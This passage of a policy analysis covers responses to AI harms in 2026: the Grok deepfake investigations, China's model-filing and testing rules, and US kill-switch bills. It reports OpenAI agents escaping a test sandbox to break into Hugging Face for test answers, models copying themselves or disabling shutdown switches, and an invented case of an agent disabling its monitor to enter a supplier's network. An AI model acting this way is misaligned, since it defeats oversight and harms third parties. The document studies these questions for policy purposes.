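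X faced too many pressures at once to single one out as the cause. Rankin (2026), in *EU launches inquiry into X over sexually explicit images*, points to pressure from European regulators. The dates fit that explanation, but they also fit pressure from Asia. X was also facing angry victims, bad publicity, and American senators who asked Apple and Google on 9 January to remove its apps. Its promise to block images "where it's illegal" suggests that legal risk mattered to X, but not which country's law worried it most.

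The result in India was easier to attribute to government action. Indian officials said on 11 January that X had acknowledged its mistakes, blocked about 3,500 pieces of content and deleted more than 600 accounts. These steps dealt with existing images and users but did not stop Grok from making more such images.

The best-documented effect of Ofcom's investigation concerned access to pornography on X. Ofcom found that accounts X had not verified as adult could sometimes reach it, and X made "immediate changes" after Ofcom raised the problem, according to Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026). Ofcom said the fault had no direct connection with the reports about Grok.

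### Did the fix work?

Reuters reporters tested Grok in mid-January, after the second change, using clothed photographs of themselves and their colleagues. The chatbot produced sexualised images in response to 45 of 55 prompts (82%). In a second round late that month, it did so for 29 of 43 (67%). With so few prompts, the drop could be due to chance.

In many of these tests, the reporters had told Grok that the person in the picture did not consent. The News International repeated this finding in October in *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026). OpenAI's, Google's and Meta's chatbots refused the same or very similar prompts, so xAI could not plausibly argue that nobody knew how to make a model refuse them.

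Reuters also found that the public Grok account was producing fewer such images. X had mostly fixed the part of the service that everyone could see. This still helped victims, because a picture posted under a woman's own photograph can spread much faster than one made in a private chat. But users could still make an image in the chatbot and post it themselves.

The legal powers had a similar gap. In February Ofcom (2026) explained that the Online Safety Act mainly covers services on which users share content with one another, so Ofcom could investigate Grok on X but not the creation of images in the standalone service. Vergnolle counts three variants of Grok and argues that, under the EU's Digital Services Act, each is either part of X or a related system that X should have assessed.

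Later evidence is more limited. Ofcom announced its own tests of X and Grok for February and March, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Office of Communications announced a behavioural audit of X and Grok*, but its October update gave no results from them. In June, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported that Grok's platform still hosted explicit images. This shows poor moderation, but it doesn't establish that Grok was still making such images, because old ones can stay online.

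### The investigations since January

Malaysia restored access to Grok on 23 January, after concluding that X had put the required safeguards in place. Indonesia followed on 1 February, on condition that X kept its promises. Around the same time, Reuters was still getting sexualised images from the chatbot in most of its attempts.

Neither Ofcom nor the Commission had announced a fine over Grok's images by early December. On 14 October Ofcom narrowed its case to X's duties on illegal content, saying this would let it move faster. It had not yet issued a provisional notice, which would let X respond before a final decision. It aimed to publish another update before the end of the year.

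The Commission is asking whether X should have sent it a risk assessment before adding Grok's functions to the platform, so its case may depend on X's risk documents. Vergnolle read X's three annual risk reports and found that none mentioned Grok as a risk. One described the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". If the law required X to assess Grok, these reports are strong evidence against the company.

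The Commission fined X €120 million in December 2025, but for other breaches, including its misleading blue checkmarks. X is challenging that fine in the EU's General Court. *EU vows to defend its stand against X* (Cook and Chan, 2026) reports that the US Justice Department applied in September 2026 to support X in the case. A fine over Grok would probably meet similar resistance from Washington. An EU ban on AI "nudification" tools took effect at the start of December, though Vergnolle questions whether Europe needed a new rule more than enforcement of the old ones.

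### Do emergency blocks punish the wrong people?

Critics say that emergency blocks hurt ordinary users and that anyone determined can get around them. Italy's experience supports both points. In *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023), the economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky compared programmers in Italy with those in other European countries. The Italians' output fell by about half in the first two working days after the ChatGPT block, then recovered. Over the same period, Italians used tools for bypassing internet restrictions more often.

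Blocking Grok in one country also could not protect people there from users abroad. Indonesia could make it harder for Indonesians to use Grok, but it could not stop a man in Canada from altering a photograph of a woman in Jakarta. When his platform faced a possible ban in Britain, Musk accused the country of wanting to suppress free speech.

The regulators did not claim that their blocks would stop everyone. Malaysia's regulator called its block a preventive and proportionate measure while legal proceedings continued. It had already sent X two notices, and in its replies X had relied mainly on users reporting bad images after the fact. Indonesia's minister described sexual deepfakes as a serious violation of human rights and dignity. On this view, a block that some people can get around still reduces casual misuse, and the company loses users until it fixes the problem.

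That reply is stronger for Grok than for ChatGPT. Most Italians used ChatGPT for harmless purposes, and the Garante could have set its nine conditions with a deadline before restricting the service. With Grok, each extra day could produce new victims, and people who lost access could use several other chatbots. But the argument only works if officials test the repair before lifting the block, and Reuters' findings from late January suggest that they did not test the chatbot thoroughly.

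Blocking a service is harder in Britain, where Ofcom must ask a court to do it. The court may order internet providers to cut off a site only where that is appropriate and proportionate to prevent significant harm. *X under formal UK probe over Grok’s sexualized images* (Figueiredo, 2026) reports that Ofcom signalled caution about using this power when it opened the case.

In July, Labour MP Jess Asato asked the High Court to order xAI to build permanent safeguards into Grok (Stanciuc, 2026, *UK MP asks High Court to force xAI to stop Grok*). Such an order would leave Grok available for other uses, and if xAI applied the safeguards worldwide, users could not avoid them by changing their apparent location. The court would still have to decide how well the safeguards must work, because xAI could not promise a perfect filter, just as Anthropic could not in June.

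## China's duty to retrain models and its power to suspend services

Chinese rules have named further training as a way to correct a model since August 2023. By contrast, Lutnick's letter to Anthropic did not specify a repair, and none of Italy's nine conditions required OpenAI to retrain the models behind ChatGPT. The Chinese duty is in the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, which the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the national internet regulator, issued with six other government bodies. The Measures also require many providers to assess and file a service before launch, whereas review before release in the United States is voluntary.

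### Correcting the model and reporting the user

Article 14 of the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) requires a provider that discovers illegal content to stop generating and transmitting it, remove it, and report to the authorities. The provider must also correct the fault through measures "such as model optimization training", in the translation AGORA reproduces. Because of the words "such as", a provider could argue that a new filter is enough. An earlier draft gave companies three months to stop the same content from recurring, but the final text sets no deadline.

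To retrain a chatbot that has explained how to make a bomb, engineers typically collect the prompts that produced the answer, pair them with acceptable replies, and train the model further on those examples. They then repeat their earlier tests to check whether the retraining has damaged anything else. Retraining makes the bad answer less likely, but a reworded question may still produce it, just as a new jailbreak may get past Anthropic's classifier.

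Article 14 also requires providers to act against people who use their services to break the law, by warning them, limiting what they can do, or suspending or closing their accounts. Providers must then keep the records and report to the authorities. These duties apply to a fraudster who asks for phishing emails, but also to someone who asks for a leaflet that officials would consider an incitement to subversion. Article 11 forbids companies to illegally retain identifiable prompts, but that gives little protection to a user whose records Article 14 requires the company to keep.

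### Inspection and suspension

Article 19 requires providers to cooperate with inspections. They must explain where their training data came from, how they labelled it and how their algorithms work, and give inspectors technical help and data. Officials must keep trade secrets confidential. Unlike the EU's rules, the article does not require inspectors to state a purpose or deadline when they request information.

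Article 21 sets out the penalties, referring first to other statutes such as the Cybersecurity Law. Where those set no penalty, regulators can issue a warning, criticise the company publicly or order it to correct the problem within a set period. They can suspend the service if the company refuses or the case is serious. Regulators can therefore enforce Article 14's duty to repair a model through a binding order. For services based abroad, Article 20 lets the CAC have other agencies take technical measures, which in practice means blocking.

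The Measures contain no appeal procedure of their own. Under China's general administrative law, a company can ask for a hearing before regulators order it to suspend business, and can seek reconsideration or sue afterwards. But regulators often begin by summoning a company to a meeting, which is usually not a formal penalty and is harder to challenge.

### How a filing works

The draft Measures would have required a security assessment for every public service. The final Article 17 requires one only for services "with public opinion attributes or social mobilization capabilities" (Library of Congress, 2023). The Measures do not define that phrase, but it can easily cover a chatbot open to the public. Article 17 also requires these providers to file their algorithms. *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析* (Xie, Ren and Zhou, 2026) explains that this duty dates from March 2022 rules on recommendation systems.

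A company applies through its local internet regulator. If it offers its own model, it needs a national filing with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) and must submit its safety assessment along with material such as its test questions and blocked keywords. If its product only calls a model that someone else has filed, it registers with the local office instead. In both cases, it must display the model's name and its filing or registration number, according to the CAC's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). Zhu and Lü (2026) warn in *企业AI备案了吗？* that businesses adding a chatbot to customer service often give too little thought to whether they can launch it straight away.

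A filing is formally a record, but it works much like a licence for a public chatbot because regulators can take down an unfiled service. Filing can also be slow. GMT8 Press' *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months* (2026) reported in February that Beijing had cut the average time to two months by giving companies one-on-one guidance.

### The test in GB/T 45654-2025

Since 1 November 2025, companies have been able to prepare for a filing with a national standard, GB/T 45654-2025. Baidu, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and MiniMax were among the organisations that drafted it. The standard lists 31 risks, from inciting subversion and promoting violence to discrimination and the disclosure of trade secrets. The translation in CSET's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2026), from a research centre at Georgetown University, gives these thresholds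 for a model's answers:

| What the test measures | Minimum question bank | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether answers contain any of the 31 risks | 2,000 | 1,000 | At least 90% of answers contain none |
| Whether the model refuses what it should refuse | 500 | 300 | It refuses at least 95% |
| Whether the model answers what it should answer | 500 | 300 | It refuses at most 5% |

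Human reviewers and automated tools each check a sample for the first test. Companies must update all the question banks at least monthly. The standard is formally a recommendation, and the refusal thresholds are in an appendix of reference methods. But according to its introduction, the standard supports filing and registration, so a company that ignored it would be taking a considerable risk.

Suppose a start-up tests a new chatbot on the smallest permitted samples. Reviewers rate 930 of 1,000 answers as clean, and the automated check rates 940 as clean. The chatbot refuses 294 of the 300 questions it should refuse, or 98%. But it refuses 24 of the 300 it should answer, or 8%. That rate is too high, and the chatbot fails the whole test because it must pass every part.

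The engineers find that a keyword filter has been blocking harmless questions about Chinese history. They narrow the filter and train the model on acceptable answers. In the second round, the model refuses 287 questions from the first group (95.7%) and 12 from the second (4%). The share of clean answers falls slightly, to 91.5% in both checks, and the model passes.

The third test keeps a company from passing with a chatbot that avoids politics altogether. The test questions that a general-purpose model should answer must cover China's political system, its history and its "heroic martyrs", among other subjects. The model's answers must not harm the "national image", one of the 31 risks.

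The 90% pass mark is fairly lenient, since a model can give 100 bad answers out of 1,000 and still pass. It can also fail completely on one risk and pass, because the score pools all the risks. If 50 of the 2,000 questions concerned terrorism and the model answered all of them badly, it could score 97.5% on the whole bank. Regulators could still object to such a result.

The model tests also set no pass mark for resisting jailbreaks, although the standard separately directs companies to monitor for malicious inputs. A model could therefore do well on ordinary questions and still be jailbroken by a determined attacker. The jailbreaks FAR.AI found for DeepSeek's V4-Pro show how much worse a model can do under attack.

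After launch, companies must keep monitoring the model, correct safety problems through further training, and repeat their internal assessment after important updates. They must tell users that repeatedly entering illegal or "unhealthy" information can lead to suspension, but each company chooses how many attempts to allow. For models that run on a phone, the standard requires companies to have a way to send out security patches and collect safety logs.

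### Filings and enforcement in numbers

By the end of 2025, 748 services had completed a national filing and 435 applications had registered locally, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026). By 31 October 2026, the totals were 1,245 and 955. Companies completed 497 national filings in those ten months, more than the 446 in all of 2025, so the requirement has not stopped them from launching many services.

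The CAC began a campaign against misuse of AI in April 2026, and unfiled models were among its first targets. By early July regulators had dealt with more than 14,000 AI products, including websites, apps and agents, according to Xinhua's *中央网信办深入开展“清朗·整治AI应用乱象”专项行动第一阶段工作* (2026). That is more than six times the number of services and applications that had filed or registered by October, so most of the products were probably small. Xinhua's *中央网信办深入开展“清朗·整治AI应用乱象”专项行动第二阶段工作* (2026) reported in September that a second phase, focused on harmful content, had dealt with more than 2,400 websites and apps and 49,000 accounts.

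These totals do not separate orders to correct from removals, so nobody outside the government can calculate how often regulators suspend a service. Reports on an earlier campaign in Shanghai are a little more specific. The campaign took down about 2,700 AI agents in 2025, according to TechNode's *Shanghai cracks down on illegal AI content on major platforms* (2025). IAPP's *Notes from the Asia-Pacific region* reports that some services in the city were suspended pending review because they had generated pornographic and violent content and their operators had skipped mandatory assessments.

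Xinhua's *国家网信办发布近期网络安全等领域执法典型案例* (2026) describes two companies that offered AI services without a security assessment. One, in Jiangsu, ran two websites that passed users' questions to several other companies' models. Regulators gave it a warning under the Interim Measures and ordered it to correct the problem. The other, in Sichuan, ran a chat and image service that added no labels to AI-generated content. Regulators ordered that service offline under other rules.

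In the clearest named case, the CAC summoned the operators of ByteDance's video editor CapCut, character app Catbox, and image and video generator Dreamina in April 2026 for failing to label AI-generated content effectively (Jiang, 2026, *China regulator flags AI labeling failures at ByteDance apps*). Local regulators were told to order corrections, issue warnings and hold the responsible staff to account (TechNode, 2026, *China penalizes AI platforms over failure to label AI generated content*). No suspension of the products was reported.

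Regulators have also pressed companies to make changes without ordering them to. In September they pressed the companies behind Doubao, Yuanbao, Qwen and ERNIE Bot to inspect their chatbots and get better at blocking content harmful to minors, according to Yangcheng Pai's *网信办督促豆包、元宝、千问等大模型整改* (2026). During the campaign's first phase, Zhipu built a model to catch users who change their apparent purpose partway through a conversation, and MiniMax blocked attempts to write viruses and phishing software. Xinhua's account does not establish how well either measure works.

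Individuals can also face criminal charges. The founder of Alien Chat, a companion app, was prosecuted over pornographic content the app generated, according to Chambers' *Cybersecurity 2026* (2026).

### What changed in 2026

Amendments to the Cybersecurity Law that took effect on 1 January 2026 added an article on AI, which supports research and calls for ethical rules and better monitoring of risks. They also raised the law's highest fine to 10 million yuan, about $1.4 million, for violations with especially serious consequences. A fine of that size would be trivial for ByteDance, and the removal of an app would hurt it far more.

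Rules on human-like AI services took effect in July. They require security at every stage of a service's life, including upgrades and closure, according to GMT8 Press' *State Internet Information Office and four other departments* (2026). A companion service needs a security assessment once it reaches thresholds such as one million registered users. The rules exclude work assistants, customer service and other products without continuing emotional interaction, as Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* explains.

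None of these rules directly addresses a model that escapes its developer's control. The standard requires regular checks for hidden backdoors in a model, but the 31 risks it lists all concern the content of training data and answers. Article 2 of the Interim Measures exempts organisations that develop AI without offering it to the public in mainland China. If a Chinese laboratory's unreleased model broke out of a test and attacked another company, as OpenAI's agents did in July, the Measures would probably not apply, though the Cybersecurity Law might.

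China's AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, which a national standards committee published in September 2025, already lists loss of human control as a risk, but it is not binding. A broader law could set binding rules. The government's planning agency said in July that it would speed up work on an AI law, according to Merits & Tree's *人工智能月刊* (2026). On 3 November it repeated that promise and also promised safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems, ifeng reported in *China fits AI with a 'safety valve'* (2026). If those standards cover training and internal testing, they will apply to the stage at which this year's American escapes happened.

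### Predictability, discretion and censorship

Chinese officials present the system as helping the industry grow safely. Article 3 of the Measures calls for "equal emphasis on development and security", and the CAC says its filings promote innovation and orderly use. The published thresholds partly support this claim. A developer in Shanghai can run the standard's tests before applying, while an American developer outside the White House's framework cannot read the government's criteria.

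But a developer can meet the numerical requirements and still not know what officials will accept. Reviewers have to decide whether an answer harms the national image or undermines social stability, and careful reviewers could easily disagree. In 2024 an employee of an AI company in Hangzhou told the Financial Times that the company's model had failed its first official test for unclear reasons, and that the company had to consult its peers and guess at what to change. The process took months. Officials in Zhejiang, the province that includes Hangzhou, now offer major platforms individual compliance consultations. These may help the companies that receive them, but they do not give other developers a published rule to follow.

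Angela Huyue Zhang, a legal scholar at the University of Southern California, has argued that China's AI rules are lenient in practice and signal support for growth while giving the public little protection. CSET also doubts that regulators can enforce the standard's stricter demands on companies that compete fiercely and release new models quickly. The growth in filings fits this view, but the thousands of products removed or corrected in 2026 suggest that small operators are treated less leniently than Zhang's argument implies.

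The political harm is easier to identify. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment wrote in 2023 that controlling information was a central goal of China's early AI rules, though not the only one. The standard lists political content as the first category of risk and requires at least 200 blocked keywords for each risk in that category, twice the minimum for each kind of discrimination. A company uses the same procedure to retrain a chatbot not to criticise the Communist Party as it does to retrain it not to give out bomb recipes, and it can lose its service for failing at either.

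Another government could use this testing method without the censorship. It could adopt the question banks, the limit on needless refusals and the duty to retest after an update, but test for risks such as cyberattacks or biological weapons instead of political ones. It would need a much higher pass mark, because a model that gave useful help with one in ten requests for a biological weapon would be far too dangerous to release.

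## Bills that would let the US government test or shut down AI systems

No American statute clearly lets a federal agency shut down a dangerous AI model, so the Commerce Department had to rely on export law instead in June 2026. In July two House members proposed giving that power to the Department of Homeland Security, and a senator proposed that developers submit new models to the NSA before release. Congress has passed neither bill.

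### The Hugging Face incident

OpenAI was testing its models' hacking ability in an environment that was supposed to have no internet access. The models found a previously unknown flaw in OpenAI's infrastructure, got online and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, to look for the answers to the test. According to *Coleman's AI Policy Update (August 3–7, 2026)*, they got in through the system for uploading datasets and spread across temporary cloud environments, abandoning each after use. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. Five days later OpenAI announced that its system was responsible, and it later brought in METR, Redwood Research and the security firm CrowdStrike to check its findings.

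### Lieu's shutdown power

Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) in the U.S. House of Representatives on 23 July. The bill would require large developers to keep the ability to stop a model from running, cut off its users, suspend particular accounts and shut the model down. The Secretary of Homeland Security would enforce this through the director of CISA, whose emergency directives currently bind only federal agencies.

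The Secretary could issue an emergency order after determining that one of four things had happened outside structured testing:

- Something interfered with a lawful instruction to shut the system down.
- The system did something its developer or operator did not intend, killing at least ten people or causing at least $100 million in economic damage.
- The system concealed a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
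- A "loss-of-control scenario" occurred.

The bill defines a loss-of-control scenario as one in which the system pursues a goal its developer or operator did not intend. The bill's examples are a system disobeying instructions in a high-stakes setting, changing safety restrictions without permission, subverting a monitor or off switch, and gaining unauthorised access to its own weights.

The thresholds for deaths and damage apply only to the second trigger, although The Next Web called the bar for intervention high, "at least on paper". An agent that deleted a customer's files to free up disk space might meet the definition of loss of control even if the customer had backups. The Secretary's response would have to be proportionate, so the deletion could hardly justify a shutdown but might justify a smaller intervention.

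An order could require any of the actions that developers must be able to take, from suspending one account to shutting down the model. The developer would have to preserve the model's weights and operating records, notify users where practicable, and confirm that it had complied. CISA would verify this, inspecting the company's premises if necessary. A developer that defied an order could face penalties of up to $20 million a day, after notice and a hearing.

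The order would have no expiry date. The developer would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, and the Secretary would have five days to answer. No answer would count as a refusal. The developer could also petition the D.C. Circuit within 60 days. The order would stay in force while the Secretary reconsidered it, and the bill does not suspend it during the court case. Unlike export law, the bill would give the developer a clear route to a judge.

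The bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee in late November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Lieu wants Congress to pass it before the session ends in early January. If that fails, someone would have to reintroduce it. Lieu would then be better placed to promote it, since Democrats will control the House and have elected him to their fourth-ranking post.

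### Would the bill have covered this year's incidents?

*Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) presents the bill as a response to both the Hugging Face attack and the problems with Fable 5, but the bill's text does not fit either very well.

The bill might not cover the attack on Hugging Face. It excludes red-teaming (deliberate attempts to expose a system's faults) and "other structured testing", and the attack began in a structured test. The bill also covers only systems that a company offers to others, and at least one of the models was unreleased. Lieu could argue that the test stopped being structured once the agents escaped, because the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, but the bill does not define "other structured testing".

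A jailbreak like the one in Fable 5 would not count as an incident unless it led to something worse, because a model that helps an attacker on request is not obviously pursuing a goal of its own.

The bill's revenue test might also exclude new models. A developer must have earned at least $500 million from "such technology" in the previous calendar year, and Fable 5, released in June 2026, earned nothing in 2025. Homeland Security could read "such technology" to include earlier Claude models, or change the definition by rule, as the bill allows. Fixing the wording before the bill passes would be safer.

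### Warner's compulsory testing

Mark Warner of Virginia, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, introduced the *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026* on 21 July 2026. The bill would make developers give the NSA access to a frontier model, including its weights, at least 21 days before release. President Trump's executive order asks for similar access but leaves it voluntary. The administration had reportedly considered compulsory reviews and dropped the idea, according to Roll Call's *Executive order sets voluntary cyber reviews for advanced AI* (2026).

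Warner's bill covers models that perform well, or that someone could modify to perform well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to national security, the economy or public health. Unlike the White House's framework, it does not exempt open models. A new board at NIST, made up of officials and outside experts, would develop the tests used to decide which models the bill covers.

Under this bill, the NSA would give the developer security advice, but the developer could ignore it and the NSA could not block a release. King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* (2026) points out that the bill does not specify what happens if the NSA needs more than 21 days or if the developer disputes the results.

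A developer that failed to give access would have seven days to withdraw the model and hand it over before facing a fine of at least $100,000 a day. The fine would accumulate for as long as the model was on the market without the NSA's advice, so a developer that gave access late might keep paying while it waited for the agency to finish.

After the Hugging Face attack, Warner said it was "precisely why we need secure testing with government agencies engaged" (Reuters, *White House monitors OpenAI's 'rogue' AI incident, lawmakers propose 'kill switch'*, 2026). But the attack happened during an internal test at OpenAI, and his bill would require access only before a public release. The NSA might have helped OpenAI build a better testing environment, but the bill would not have required OpenAI to use it.

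The Senate referred the bill to its Commerce Committee. It had no co-sponsors in August, according to AIP's *Secure AI Development Act of 2026*. King & Spalding thought the bill was unlikely to pass in its current form before the session ended.

### The bills that followed

On 16 September, Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, asked the Senate to pass his AI Emergency Button Act by unanimous consent. The bill would require advanced models to have a kill switch but let the companies decide whether to use it. Rand Paul of Kentucky's objection alone was enough to block it. Paul wanted a committee to study the risks first and asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that analyses prescriptions, according to The Express Tribune's *US Senate blocks AI 'kill switch' bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026).

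A week later, Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a permanent ban on superintelligence and a cabinet department to police the AI industry (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*).

There has been more negotiation over the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill that would require independent audits. The version introduced in July would bar states from adding their own audit and incident-reporting requirements. On 19 November its Democratic sponsor, Lori Trahan, published an outline that would keep stricter state laws, but Broadband Breakfast noted that no new bill text had followed.

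### What an emergency power has to settle

Any law of this kind has to answer the questions in the table. The last column gives one possible set of stricter terms.

| Question | Lieu's bill | A stricter version |
|---|---|---|
| What triggers an order? | An incident that has already happened | An incident or an imminent risk, with a minimum level of harm |
| What must officials prove? | The Secretary "determines" that it happened | Written reasons and evidence that a judge can examine |
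| Who decides? | Homeland Security, after consulting Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence | The same, with a second agency's consent for a full shutdown |
| Does the company get notice? | Not before the order | A few hours to respond, unless harm is under way |
| How long does the order last? | No limit | 72 hours, unless a judge extends it |
| Who hears an appeal? | The Secretary, then the D.C. Circuit | A judge, within days |
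| Who pays for a mistaken order? | No compensation | The government, if officials had no reasonable basis |
| What stays secret? | The company's confidential information | The same, but officials publish the order and their reasons |
| What about rivals? | Each order concerns one company | Officials check other models for the same fault |

Congress already puts some of these limits, such as a stated duration, on CISA's emergency directives. Lieu's bill would affect many more people, but its only such limit is that an order must be proportionate.

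It is harder to decide when officials may stop a model. If they must wait for an incident, they cannot prevent the first one. But almost any capable model might cause a disaster, so a power to act on risk alone could justify stopping any of them. Requiring written evidence of an imminent risk would narrow the power without making officials wait for an incident.

A company that expects an order to cost it weeks of revenue has a reason to keep quiet about a fault. Compensation would weaken that reason, but officials who had to pay for every mistake might hesitate when they should act. Limiting compensation to orders with no reasonable basis would spare them from paying for honest mistakes.

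### An invented incident

Suppose a large developer updates its established model on a Friday. Thousands of businesses use the model's agents to manage their servers.

- **Monday, 2 a.m.** A monitor keeps stopping an agent at a shipping company. The agent disables the monitor and uses a password it has found to enter a supplier's network. Under Lieu's bill, this is a loss-of-control scenario.
- **5 a.m.** The developer's staff notice and suspend the shipping company's account, then find two more customers with the same problem. The bill gives them 15 days to report it, but they telephone CISA immediately.
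- **7 a.m.** CISA's officials read the logs and consult the other agencies. They have grounds for an order but must decide how much to stop, because hospitals use the same model to summarise patients' notes. The bill tells officials to consider disruption to critical infrastructure when they write their rules, but does not repeat this for emergency orders.
- **10 a.m.** The Secretary orders the developer to cut the agents off from servers everywhere and leave the rest of the service running. The developer complies, saves its records and tells its customers.
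- **Tuesday, 8 a.m.** Engineers trace the fault to Friday's update and ask to restart the agents on the previous version. The Secretary has until Sunday morning to answer.
- **Thursday, 10 a.m.** Under a 72-hour limit, the order would end now unless officials persuaded a judge that the previous version had the same fault. Under the bill, it continues.

Some customers would switch to a rival's agents on Monday afternoon. If those agents could disable their monitors in the same way, the order would have moved the danger to another company. CISA would therefore need to question the other developers that day.

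### What a halt would stop

Closing public access to a hosted model is technically simple, as Anthropic showed in June, but the developer's staff and research agents could still use the model. Most of this year's escapes happened during such internal use, so an order would have to cover it to prevent similar escapes.

Engineers train a model on thousands of chips and regularly save copies of the unfinished model. They can stop training and later resume from the last copy, losing some recent work and paying for idle chips in the meantime. The saved copies still work after training stops, so an inspector would have to check that nobody was using them or had moved the training to another data centre.

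OpenAI has twice paused training without a government order. On 18 August it announced a two-week pause of some reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from the results, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules* (2026). It also paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access.

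OpenAI reports in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that a central system can now stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order. That is strong evidence that a developer can obey quickly, but the 35 seconds don't include the time before someone gives the order. Lieu says the agents in the Hugging Face attack took tens of thousands of actions, so detection may matter more than the speed of the switch. A program an agent has already started on someone else's server could also keep running after the model stops. Semafor's *US lawmakers propose AI kill switch bill* reports that models have tried to copy themselves, hide their motives or disable the switch.

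Lieu's bill has no clause on training, and no government appears to have ordered a developer to stop a training run because the model was dangerous. The closest precedents concern personal data. In July 2024 Brazil's data-protection authority ordered Meta to stop training generative AI on Brazilians' personal data, with a daily fine for disobedience. Meta could still train on other data, and the authority lifted the order about two months later.

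### The case for a statute

Lieu's best evidence for his bill is the June order. In *AI is already too powerful* (Lieu, 2026), he objects that the US government had no defined thresholds and no options between inaction and a worldwide shutdown. "Emergencies are the wrong time to invent procedure," he writes. He compares his bill to the laws that let regulators recall cars, toys and contaminated food.

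Anthropic's Dario Amodei has also called for a statutory power with safeguards. A developer could reasonably prefer one, because without it officials can still rely on the disputed export power and telephone calls. But a statute would restrain officials only if it replaced those methods. Lieu's bill does not limit Commerce's export powers, so a Secretary of Commerce who found the new procedure slow could send another letter under those powers.

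Lieu also cites a poll in which 86% of voters supported requiring companies to keep the ability to shut down their models. The result does not show how many want the government to decide when to use that ability.

### The case against

The power over individual accounts raises the strongest civil-liberties objection. Developers would have to be able to suspend any user whom the Secretary identified as posing a risk of breaking the law or the company's terms of service. An emergency order could require such a suspension, and only the company could appeal. A journalist who lost access to a model this way would have to rely on the developer to object or find another legal claim. Congress could remove most of this danger by limiting suspensions to accounts involved in the incident and giving their owners a hearing.

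A president could also misuse the power against a company he disliked. A federal judge has already found that the Pentagon unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic, and the loss-of-control definition is broad enough to provide a pretext. Judicial review would help, but it might be slow, since the D.C. Circuit took more than six months to rule on the Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic.

Businesses mainly worry about losing a service they depend on through no fault of their own. Lieu's bill partly addresses this by asking Homeland Security to consider rules for moving customers to a backup system or an earlier version. According to King & Spalding, some leading developers would prefer an industry body that sets its own standards, modelled on the one that oversees American stockbrokers. Such a body could write technical rules faster than Congress, but its members would have to be willing to stop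 their own and one another's products.

Kennedy's proposal to leave the switch with companies avoids the danger of political misuse. It would have been enough in August and September, when OpenAI chose to pause. It would fail if a developer disagreed about the danger or would lose too much by stopping while its rivals continued, and this is the main situation in which the government would need its own power.
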